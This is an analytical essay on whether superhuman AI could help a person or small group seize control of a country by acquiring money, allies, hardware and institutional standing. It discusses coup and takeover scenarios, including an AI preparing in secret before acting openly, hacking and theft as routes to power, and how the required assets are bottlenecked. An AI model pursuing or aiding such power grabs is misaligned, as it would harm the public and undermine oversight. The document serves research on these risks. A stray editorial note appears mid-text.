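# Whether superhuman AI could supply the money, allies and hardware its controller lacks

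## What would someone who controls superhuman AI still need?

Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for gaining power, and that runs in very many copies. Its controller is the person or group whose instructions it follows. A small number of researchers study whether one person or a handful of people could use such AI to take control of a country. Ruling a country takes money, people who cooperate, machines and weapons, and a recognised position from which to give orders. A controller might have the AI but none of these, and whether the AI could obtain them is an open question.

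Who could plausibly seize power depends partly on how quickly a good enough AI could supply the money, allies and hardware its controller lacks. If it could do so quickly, anyone who gets hold of the best AI is a candidate, including an employee who misuses it or a thief who copies it, and the most valuable safeguard is control over access to the AI. If it would take a long time, the candidates are mainly people who already hold office, command troops or run very large organisations, and the most important safeguards are those within their institutions.

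Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar lean towards the slower picture in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as likely culprits. But one of their scenarios leans the other way. In it, an AI company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars, builds factories and general-purpose robots, and converts them to military use when the government tries to break it up. This is bootstrapping, which means using the AI to obtain the missing assets, then using those to obtain more. Hadshar's own profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, is more guarded. It points out that very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, because the people who run them now will fight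 to keep their power.

### How capable the AI would have to be

The Forethought report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in the domains critical for seizing political control: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. The comparison is per unit of computation, so a system that beat an expert only by using vastly more computing power would not qualify. The definition also covers physical work, such as controlling robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. The AI's controller would still need to obtain the robots, even if the AI might be able to operate them perfectly.

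The number and speed of AI systems matter as much as their skill. Forethought estimates that if superhuman AI systems matched the human brain's efficiency by 2030, AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock, each doing a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day.

The AI systems of late 2026 meet only parts of this definition. They match or beat skilled people at some persuasion and hacking tasks, but people still set the direction of longer research projects, and robots cannot yet generally replace soldiers or manual workers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, where developers can train a system on automatic feedback.

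### Complementary assets

In a 1986 paper, "Profiting from Technological Innovation", the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often see others collect the profits. His answer supplies terms for what someone who controls superhuman AI would still need. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, opens with the British firm EMI. EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield did the research behind the CAT scanner, which Teece calls the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost market leadership within six years, and by the eighth year had left the business to companies that had entered later.

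Teece argues that know-how almost never earns money alone. Someone has to combine it with complementary assets, which are other capabilities such as competitive manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. These assets differ in how closely they fit the innovation. A factory for running shoes is generic, since it uses mostly general-purpose equipment. An asset is specialised if the dependence between it and the innovation runs in only one direction, and cospecialised if each depends on the other. When Mazda introduced the rotary engine, for example, it needed special repair shops, and those shops needed the engine.

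This difference determines how an innovator can get the assets it lacks. A contract is usually enough for a generic asset. If the asset must be tailored to the invention, one or both sides have to invest in something that becomes worthless if the relationship breaks down, so the innovator may do better to build or buy the asset. Doing so takes time, which the innovator has only if rivals cannot copy the invention.

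Someone who wants to use superhuman AI to gain power, rather than profit, needs four complementary assets: money, allies, hardware and institutional standing. Money is the most generic of the four. Hardware ranges from ordinary servers, which anyone can rent, to specialised factories, which few people can buy quickly. Allies are the people whose cooperation the plan requires. Institutional standing is the recognised authority to sign an order, command a unit or award a contract and have others treat the act as valid.

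Arms makers are already in a similar position. They build fighter aircraft, but when the AXRP interviewer raised the comparison, Davidson knew of no case in which one had used its own products to stage a coup. He gave two explanations. First, the weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and have a strong commitment to the rule of law. Second, a country buys from several manufacturers, which would have to collude.

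Teece's framework fits the problem imperfectly. A would-be ruler is in one respect worse placed than EMI was, because the owner of a sales network generally wants to be paid, whereas a general or a judge may refuse at any price and may have the buyer arrested. But AI that met Forethought's definition could do much of the work of designing a factory, negotiating with investors and recruiting a sales force, which EMI's CAT scanner could not. The AI might therefore help to produce its own complements. Nearly all the disagreement about bootstrapping is about how far that help would go.

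### Three controllers and what they start with

How much a controller still needs depends on who they are. The table compares a head of state, the chief executive of a leading AI company, and an outsider with neither office nor great wealth.

| Asset | Head of state | AI company chief executive | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | Must obtain it from developers by purchase, law or pressure | Has the best systems by default | Must steal or misuse it, then find chips to run it |
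| Money | A public budget, within legal limits | Company revenue and investors' capital | Little |
| Allies | Party, appointees and officials, many of them loyal to the law first | Staff and business partners, few with military weight | Few or none |
| Hardware | The state's weapons, which still need soldiers | Data centres, but no army | Ordinary or rented machines |
| Institutional standing | Legal authority over government and armed forces | Authority inside one company | None |

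The first two columns are nearly opposite. Davidson told AXRP that a company gets exclusive access to its AI by default, while a head of state would have to intervene substantially in the AI's development to get the same access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the ability to build new models lies mainly in the frontier laboratories, which makes them indispensable partners for governments and powerful actors in their own right. But a head of state can act openly, claiming a legitimate reason for each step. A company chief executive who wanted AI in the armed forces to obey him would have to hide its loyalty to him, perhaps for years, from people looking for it.

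A head of state may have the weapons but still lack the allies. Davidson thinks it would be very hard for an American president to get soldiers to actively help overturn the constitution, because they are loyal to it and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Forethought assumes an AI company's budget and data centres when it describes millions or billions of AI copies. An outsider who ran the same software on a few rented machines would have a superb adviser but not a workforce. They would need more computing hardware even before they needed robots or weapons.

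### When a shortage binds

An asset is binding when its shortage sets the limit on what the controller can do, however good the AI is. Economists usually express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the usual division to AI research. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, with 1 as the case in between.

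A production function with constant elasticity and equal weights on its two inputs looks like this:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is cognitive labour, K is all the other assets together, Y is what the controller can achieve, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If K is fixed at 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). One unit of cognitive labour then gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.82 and a hundred give 1.98. Even unlimited cognitive labour would only double the output from one unit. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L, and a millionfold increase in cognitive labour raises output a thousandfold.

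In the low-elasticity case, K is the main limit on output. Once L has reached 100, doubling it raises output by only about 0.5%, while doubling K nearly doubles output.

The starting stock of K also matters, and it distinguishes the outsider from the other two controllers. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is always twice K, so someone who starts with a K of 0.01, a hundredth of what the better-placed controller has, can never get past 0.02. At an elasticity of 1, the same person with a million units of cognitive labour reaches 100, a tenth of what the better-placed controller gets, but a better AI can make up the difference.

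These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the elasticity between superhuman cognitive labour and political allies, and a single K lumps together four very different assets. The closest evidence comes from a narrower debate about whether a fixed stock of chips would hold back AI systems that do AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same formula to that question. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. One of them, an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, implies a cap of about six times.

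The Forethought note gives several reasons to distrust such caps. Economists often estimated these figures where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and applying them to superhuman AI means extending them by many orders of magnitude. Longer-run estimates are higher, perhaps because people reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. For AI research, the note's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2, which implies a cap of 32, and 0, which implies no cap.

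I would not carry that guess over to seizing power without a discount, though a first-person guess has no place in

 *[drafting slip: delete this unfinished paragraph; the text continues below]*

That guess applies only partly to seizing power. Just as a laboratory can redesign its experiments to use fewer chips, a controller can look for a plan that needs fewer soldiers. Forethought's coup report notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out. But a controller has less room to redesign a plan that needs a court's ruling or a minister's signature.

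Economic models of advanced AI also assume different elasticities of substitution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between thinking and physical capital, which includes robots and computers, even once AI can replace people in every essential task. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 for research and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, taken from labour's share of research spending. With these values, a millionfold increase in cognitive labour raises the combined research input about 16,000-fold. Both elasticities are modelling choices, and neither model is about political power.

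The formula also assumes there is only one route to the goal. Forethought's note on compute calls it a "weakest link" function, because one stalled input holds back everything else, and contrasts it with a "strongest link" picture, in which there are several routes and only one has to work. Both apply to a controller. Any given plan may fail because one asset is missing, but a controller with too few soldiers can look for a plan that relies on an election or a company instead.

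### Replacing an asset or obtaining it

The AI can overcome a shortage by substituting for the missing asset, as when robots do the work of soldiers, or by acquiring it, as when the AI earns money or recruits people. In the formula, substitution raises the elasticity and acquisition raises K. If the elasticity were 2, a controller with a million units of cognitive labour and no other assets would still reach an output of 250,000, but at an elasticity of 1 or below, the output would be zero.

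AI's ability to replace what its controller lacks matters most for allies. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million, and whoever runs such an undertaking has to convince its workers that it is at least acceptable. An AI workforce removes that need, but it often shifts the shortage to another resource. Robot soldiers require factories, materials and money, so a controller who no longer lacks allies may be limited by hardware instead.

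Acquisition can start sooner, because the money, people and machines already exist. But it leaves the controller dependent on others. Employees can resign or talk to journalists, investors can ask what their money is paying for, and suppliers can cancel orders.

Institutional standing is the hardest of the four to replace. Davidson told AXRP that once a government body runs on a leader's AI, opponents' AI could still analyse and recommend but would have no legal authority to act. An outsider's AI would also lack that authority, however good its advice. Its controller would have to win office, make a deal with someone who holds it, or build enough hard power (the ability to coerce by force) for formal authority to matter less.

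Gains in one asset can help with the others. Hadshar expects wealth to buy political influence, and control of institutions to make it easier to gather wealth and steer information. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* likewise treats economic, military and ideological power as tending to convert into political power. A head of state or a chief executive already has a lot of at least one asset, but an outsider has to start with the AI alone. The outsider would probably begin with money, because it requires the least trust and permission from other people.

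## Does intelligence by itself bring the means to act?

People mostly get money, allies and machines by thinking, planning and talking to other people. The argument for bootstrapping is that an AI better than anyone at these activities could get all three faster than anyone. Writers on AI risk developed this argument for an AI that turns against humanity, so it needs adjusting for one that obeys a controller. An obedient AI doesn't need to escape, and it starts with at least one human who can sign contracts, open a bank account or stand for office, though the police can arrest that person.

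### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers", the skills he thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, lists them with their uses. The right-hand column below matches them to the complementary assets a controller needs.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Asset it might supply |
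|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI itself | Better AI |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | None directly, but better use of all of them |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering what people do | Allies |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Hardware and money |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance | Hardware, once someone builds it |
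| Economic productivity | Making money | Money |

Institutional standing is missing from the table, because other people have to confer it.

Bostrom also counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. Forethought's definition of superhuman AI requires only that the AI outperform the top human experts. An AI could therefore invest better than any fund manager and still fall far short of Bostrom's economic superpower.

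An AI with one superpower is supposed to gain the others through AI research. An AI that is good at improving AI can build itself the skills it lacks, such as social skills. This could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI emerges with all six superpowers, prepares in secret and then acts openly. Gaining new mental skills happens inside a data centre, but turning those skills into money, and money into force, also takes other people's cooperation or physical work. Most of the dispute about bootstrapping is over those later steps.

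Bostrom's main evidence that intelligence brings power is that a modest gain in mental faculties over other apes made humans dominant. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such power. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

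One participant in the reading group argued that intelligence alone does not explain human dominance either. People 20,000 years ago had roughly modern brains but less knowledge and fewer tools and institutions. Another replied that even Stone Age people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If accumulated culture is most of the explanation, AI has a head start, because developers train it on much of what people have written. But the tools and institutions built with that knowledge already have owners.

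### Numbers in place of genius

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that even AI systems with only roughly human skills would be "a civilization-level problem" if they wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people. In his illustration, developers build human-level AI by 2036 and can soon run several hundred million copies for about a year. They can run so many because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and the chips that trained the first copy can be used to run the others. Any copy that earns more than its computing costs can help pay for another.

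The argument applies quite well to a controller. Governments and large companies depend on ordinary competence, and a hundred million competent assistants could do the desk jobs of a treasury, a law firm and a weapons laboratory at once.

The argument has several weak points. Nobody has ever managed a hundred million new workers who arrived within a year, and many of them might have little to do outside computer-based work. Copies of one system would also share its blind spots, so if one misjudged how an army officer would react, the rest probably would too. Finally, Karnofsky compared AI systems as a group with humanity as a group, but a controller would benefit only from the copies he commands, and he might face rivals and a government with millions of their own. The chief executive of an AI company comes closest to having the workforce Karnofsky described.

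### Chess with unequal pieces

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, compares facing a superhuman AI with playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. A weaker player can't predict Carlsen's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, but can easily predict that he will win. AISafety.info argues that people can likewise expect a superhuman AI to get what it wants without being able to say how. It adds that this holds only if the space of strategies is large and complex, because otherwise there would be no surprising moves to find.

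The real world meets that condition. But chess also gives both players the same pieces and a full view of the board, and a controller may have neither. Players sometimes even out a game by removing some of the stronger side's pieces. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess engine Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started each game without a knight. Komodo was much the better player, but its skill did not make up for the missing knight. Engines have improved since, so a grandmaster would probably need a bigger advantage now.

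The Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, gives a rough way to picture the trade-off. A player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − h)/400))

where D is the player's rating advantage and h is the handicap, converted into rating points. An 800-point advantage with no handicap gives an expected score of 0.99. A handicap worth 600 points lowers it to 0.76, and one worth 1,000 points lowers it to 0.24. So skill can compensate for missing pieces up to a point, and more skill moves that point. At the extreme it stops helping altogether: a player with only a king cannot deliver checkmate, however well he plays.

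An outsider with stolen AI and a few rented machines is a little like the chess player with only a king, but he can add to what he has. He can earn money and hire people, and some of the people opposing him may change sides. He can also start before anyone knows to oppose him. These advantages are the reason to take bootstrapping seriously.

Other differences favour his opponents. They can bring in more players, and they can change the rules. One participant in the reading group expected the world to close electronic markets if a single AI came to dominate share trading. Developers can test and improve a chess engine over many practice games under exactly the rules it will face, but nobody can rehearse a seizure of power thousands of times with the real generals and judges.

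The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish, a leading engine, can easily beat any human yet misjudges certain positions that a beginner would understand. An AI might likewise be able to take over while remaining bad at some things. A human playing Stockfish rarely gets the chance to steer the game into one of those positions, but a government that knew an AI's weaknesses and controlled the territory might have more chances to exploit them.

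### Amodei's limits

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats intelligence as one factor of production among several in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He points out that an air force without enough planes gains little by hiring more pilots (excerpted in Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). He suggests asking how much a little more intelligence helps when it is already very high, and what limits results instead.

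He names five limits, which the online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises. Experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody has yet. Some systems are so complex that a smarter mind can predict them only slightly better. People may resist, or the law may require their involvement. Physical laws set absolute bounds.

All five apply to someone seeking power. New weapons need testing, and factories take time to build. No database records whether a particular colonel would obey an unlawful order, and even the colonel may not know. A coup's outcome depends on what each officer expects the others to do, so it is hard to predict even for someone who knows them all.

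Amodei does not expect these limits to hold AI back for long. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He wrote that intelligence would at first be heavily bottlenecked by the other factors and would then increasingly "route around" them, but he left open how fast and in what order. He thought AI that improves AI would matter less than people imagine, because the other factors would still set the pace. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of powerful AI and gives this as the level at which he starts to worry about civilisation as a whole. So he believes both that returns to intelligence diminish and that AI at this level is very dangerous.

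Readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei had set the limits too tight. One objected that he gave no reason for progress to stop at AI slightly smarter than the smartest people. Another asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck had no way round it once AI had spent many times more thought on it than civilisation has spent on any subject. A third noted that Amodei himself credits biology's biggest advances to a few tools that overcame complexity and missing data, and saw no reason why such tools should exist only in biology.

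Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) presents the most extreme version of this view. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, holds that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest channel to the outside world would easily become independent of human infrastructure. He also expects it to learn from much less evidence than people need, though he grants that there is a theoretical limit. One bit of new information can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, so singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 yes-or-no observations. Human scientists often need far more, so there may be a lot of room for improvement. But even a system at the limit would need some observations, and some of them are risky for its controller to make. For example, the surest way to find out whether a colonel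 would join a plot is to ask him, and he might report it.

Yudkowsky's claim depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". An AI that beats the best human experts may still fall far short of the system he has in mind, and his claim leaves largely open how long the first steps would take.

One of Amodei's limits also needs revising for a controller who wants to seize power illegally. Amodei assumed that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to speed things up, which makes some human constraints stricter for it than for a criminal. This controller would want an AI that would do both. Such an AI would give him more options, but he would still face the people who would resist him.

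### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that talk of "superintelligence" conflates capability with power, the ability to change one's environment. A better design can make an AI system more capable, but its power also depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, and that they should be. An AI does not get closer to removing these limits by redesigning itself, which is why the guide says so little about self-improvement. Its example is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the harm from the delay is obvious to everyone. A more intelligent AI would not solve such a problem,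 because the difficulty is in reforming the institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that chess is a good model for most real tasks. Huge amounts of fast calculation give a decisive advantage in chess, but they think a well-trained team with simple tools can already forecast almost as well as chance and missing information allow. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat such teams at forecasting events like elections. Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that people will have AI among their tools.

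Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical usefulness and that safety-critical industries adopt new technology slowly. But the critic thinks that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and that the word "normal" understates this. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

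Their case is stronger against an AI acting alone than against a human controller. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises it, they expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI. A head of state or a chief executive is such a person, and can lift some of the external limits by giving an order. Millions of doctors and firms across an economy may also take decades to change how they work, but a controller needs only his own organisation to adopt the AI thoroughly. He still faces the barriers he has no authority over, and an outsider faces nearly all of them.

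### Many routes, each with many steps

The two sides in these disputes count different things. People who expect bootstrapping to work point to the number of routes, only one of which has to succeed. AISafety.info lists making money, persuading people, hacking, copying the AI onto more computers, inventing new technology, combining all of these, and doing things nobody has thought of. Sceptics point out that any single route involves many steps, and that every step has to work.

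Both are right about the arithmetic. Suppose a route has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If there are ten such routes, also independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.107)^10, or about 68%.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, however. Whether the AI is really as good as its controller believes affects all of them, and so does how alert the authorities are. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In the favourable one each step succeeds 95% of the time, and in the unfavourable one 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the results change:

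| | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One route of ten steps | 11% | 31% |
| At least one of ten routes | 68% | 56% |

Correlation nearly triples the chance that a single route succeeds, because successes cluster. Multiplying ten separate probabilities, as sceptics tend to do, therefore gives too low an estimate. But failures cluster too, so having many routes helps less than it seems. In the unfavourable situation, the ten routes combined have only a 13% chance of success.

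A step that every route shares limits the overall chance of success. If all of an outsider's plans start with getting a large number of chips, and he has a 30% chance of doing that, his overall chance can't exceed 30%, however many plans he has. AISafety.info's list has some of this problem, because making money and persuading people look like separate routes but most serious plans would need both.

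If the controller can try each step twice, and the tries are independent, a step's chance of success rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing a single ten-step route rises from 11% to 66%. A good planner recovers from many failures this way, which is probably the best reason to expect superhuman AI to do better than a list of obstacles would suggest. Retrying works well for steps that can fail without attracting attention, such as an investment or a piece of research, but a failed approach to an army commander may end this plan and all the others. The three controllers also differ in their ability to retry. A head of state who loses a court case can often try again with a new order, but an outsider whose theft of an AI system is discovered may not get another chance.

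### Bottlenecks in today's software industry

Software development offers a partial test, because AI already does much of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and tracked the effects from the first lines of code to the finished product.

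AI coding tools increased developers' output less at each stage from writing code to releasing software. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes saved together), 1.5 times as many projects and 1.3 times as many releases. The researchers attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the people who still have to review, combine and approve the work.

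One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. If the next stage depends equally on both, the model behind that estimate implies that doubling the supply of code raises that stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

This is good evidence that a large gain in capability can produce a much smaller gain in results, even in an industry that welcomes AI. It is weaker evidence about superhuman AI. The cap exists only while people are needed at the later stages, and in the same model it disappears if AI can do every stage without review. People review the work today largely because the tools make mistakes. An AI better than the best engineers would make fewer, and it could check its own work. Newer tools have already had a larger effect on releases.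 Autocomplete alone raised them by 10%, and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by 20%. Demirer and colleagues also warn that they could measure quality only indirectly, that they did not cover software companies write for internal use, and that other industries may differ.

Their data on users are harder to dismiss. The number of new apps had risen noticeably since mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch was flat in all four. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people take time to find and adopt new ones. Better AI would fix poor quality but not slow adoption, because a chief executive who can tell his own engineers to stop reviewing the AI's code still cannot order the public to use what it makes.

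## Could the AI earn or raise enough money?

Customers and investors can provide money without sharing, or even knowing, the controller's aims. An AI could get money by selling its own work, inventing products, trading or attracting investment. Each source has a limit, and the companies that build today's best AI have already tested some of these limits with very large sums.

### Selling the AI's work

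Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it reached $33.24 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic published these figures itself as it prepared for its initial public offering (IPO).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, against about $17 billion for its rival Anthropic. The OpenAI figure is less certain because it comes from one unnamed person, and the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

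AI companies often quote a run rate instead, which projects recent sales over a full year. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, puts OpenAI's at $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, had put it near $70 billion in late September. The two reports conflict unless they measure different things. The later figure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $68 billion a year.

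Customers' budgets limit how much an AI could earn. Anthropic valued the world's knowledge work in 2025 at about $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. No seller could collect all of that, since customers switch to AI largely to save money. If an AI did a tenth of the work at a tenth of the human price, it would earn $400 billion a year.

Competition between AIs pushes the price down further, because customers compare an AI with the next-best AI as well as with an employee's salary. Pinterest told investors that using open models trained on its own data instead of closed ones had cut the cost of some operations by more than 92%, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026). Customers can also leave quickly. Anthropic, for example, charges mostly by use, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first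 nine months of 2026.

A company whose AI was clearly better than everyone else's would face much less of this pressure. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, and insiders blamed the stall largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. So customers pay for quality, and a superhuman AI could probably earn far more than current models as long as nobody else had one.

The controller would have to decide how much access to the AI to sell. If he sold access to the best model, rivals and people who would oppose a seizure of power could use it too. Selling access would also leave less computing power for his own plans. He could keep the best model for himself and sell a weaker one, but he would then give up part of his advantage over competitors.

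### Inventing products

The controller can profit from the AI's inventions without giving anyone else access to the AI. The AI could design software, games, materials or drugs, and the controller could sell them or license them to established companies.

Software is the quickest to produce, but app-store figures collected by Demirer and colleagues suggest that releasing many more products doesn't necessarily attract more use. Drugs can be worth much more. Merck's cancer treatment Keytruda, one of the world's best-selling medicines, brought in about $29.5 billion in 2024. But a new drug must first go through clinical trials, which usually take years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. AI could choose better drug candidates and design better trials, but measuring five-year survival would still take at least five years.

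Licensing a drug at an early stage brings in money sooner but at a lower price. The buyer pays for the trials and keeps most of the later profit, as Teece's account of complementary assets would predict. Patents help the inventor bargain, but patent offices publish applications, usually after 18 months, so competitors and their AI systems can study them.

### How much a market can absorb

Financial trading looks ideal for an outsider because it needs no customers or factories, and a better forecast turns into money within days. The best-known example of what better forecasts can earn is the Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the fund's average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% before fees.

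At a 66% annual return, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Medallion never grew close to that size, because Renaissance kept the fund to roughly $10 billion, closed it to outside investors and paid out profits. If a fund stays at $10 billion, the same return yields $66 billion over a decade.

Renaissance capped the fund because large trades move prices. A buyer who wants many shares has to pay more and more for them. Traders often use a square-root rule to estimate the cost, which gives a simple formula for the profit on one trade:

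profit = Q × (a − σ√(Q/V))

Q is the amount traded, V is the total value of that share traded in a day, σ is its usual daily price movement, and a is the trader's edge, his expected gain before trading costs. Profit is highest when Q = V(2a/3σ)², where it equals a × Q/3.

Suppose $1 billion of a share changes hands each day, its price usually moves 2% a day, and the AI has an edge of 0.5%. The most profitable trade is then about $28 million and earns about $46,000. If the AI found such an opportunity in a hundred shares on each of 250 trading days, it would make about $1.2 billion a year.

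Better forecasts would raise this ceiling. With an edge of 1%, the best trade is four times as large and earns eight times as much, so the yearly total rises to about $9 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that Medallion's cap need not apply to every trader. The edge still can't be larger than the errors in market prices, which shrink as the AI and its competitors trade on them. Trading could therefore make an outsider very rich, but it is unlikely to pay for an army.

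The AI could also steal money. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. But theft prompts investigations, and stolen money is hard to spend openly.

### Attracting investors

Investors can provide in a day money that would take years to earn from customers, because they pay for expected future profit. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, a record according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). About $79 billion went to the company and the rest to shareholders who sold. It raised another $26 billion privately from technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At the end of the first day's trading, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including all the shares it may still have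 to issue.

Forethought expects that AI that surpasses human experts could generate trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. The Anthropic listing makes this easier to believe, since investors put so much money into a company whose AI does not yet surpass human experts. But raising $1 trillion would take nine or ten fundraisings of that size.

The amount investors can or will supply is also limited. OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still had trouble finding enough buyers, according to a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources and was relayed by ynet. One reason was that Anthropic had just raised so much money from many of the same investors. Expectations for Anthropic's valuation had also fallen by hundreds of billions of dollars in the weeks before it listed, partly because technology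 shares were dropping. A superhuman AI could write a better pitch, but it might not be able to raise trillions from investors who were running out of cash or wanted to reduce their risk.

An outsider could also attract investors, but he would first have to give them a reason to invest. If he showed them a stolen AI, he might lose it. He could instead show them good trading results or a valuable invention without saying how he got them. Investors would then judge him by those results or that invention, and they would probably offer him millions or billions long before they offered him trillions.

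### Revenue and spendable money

The controller could not spend all of these sums as he likes, because revenue first has to cover computing, wages and other costs. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in nine months, but its operations generated only $6.6 billion in cash, or about 20 cents for each dollar of revenue. Its widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 makes its finances look worse than they were. Most of that loss was an accounting adjustment to the value of financing agreements, and the operating loss was $693 million.

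OpenAI is spending much more than it earns. It was on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to a single source cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Another report, which includes share-based pay, puts the loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI said it ended the quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

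Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they have. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Estimates for Anthropic are more than $500 billion with six partners over ten years (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and some $900 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*). The totals probably cover different sets of agreements.

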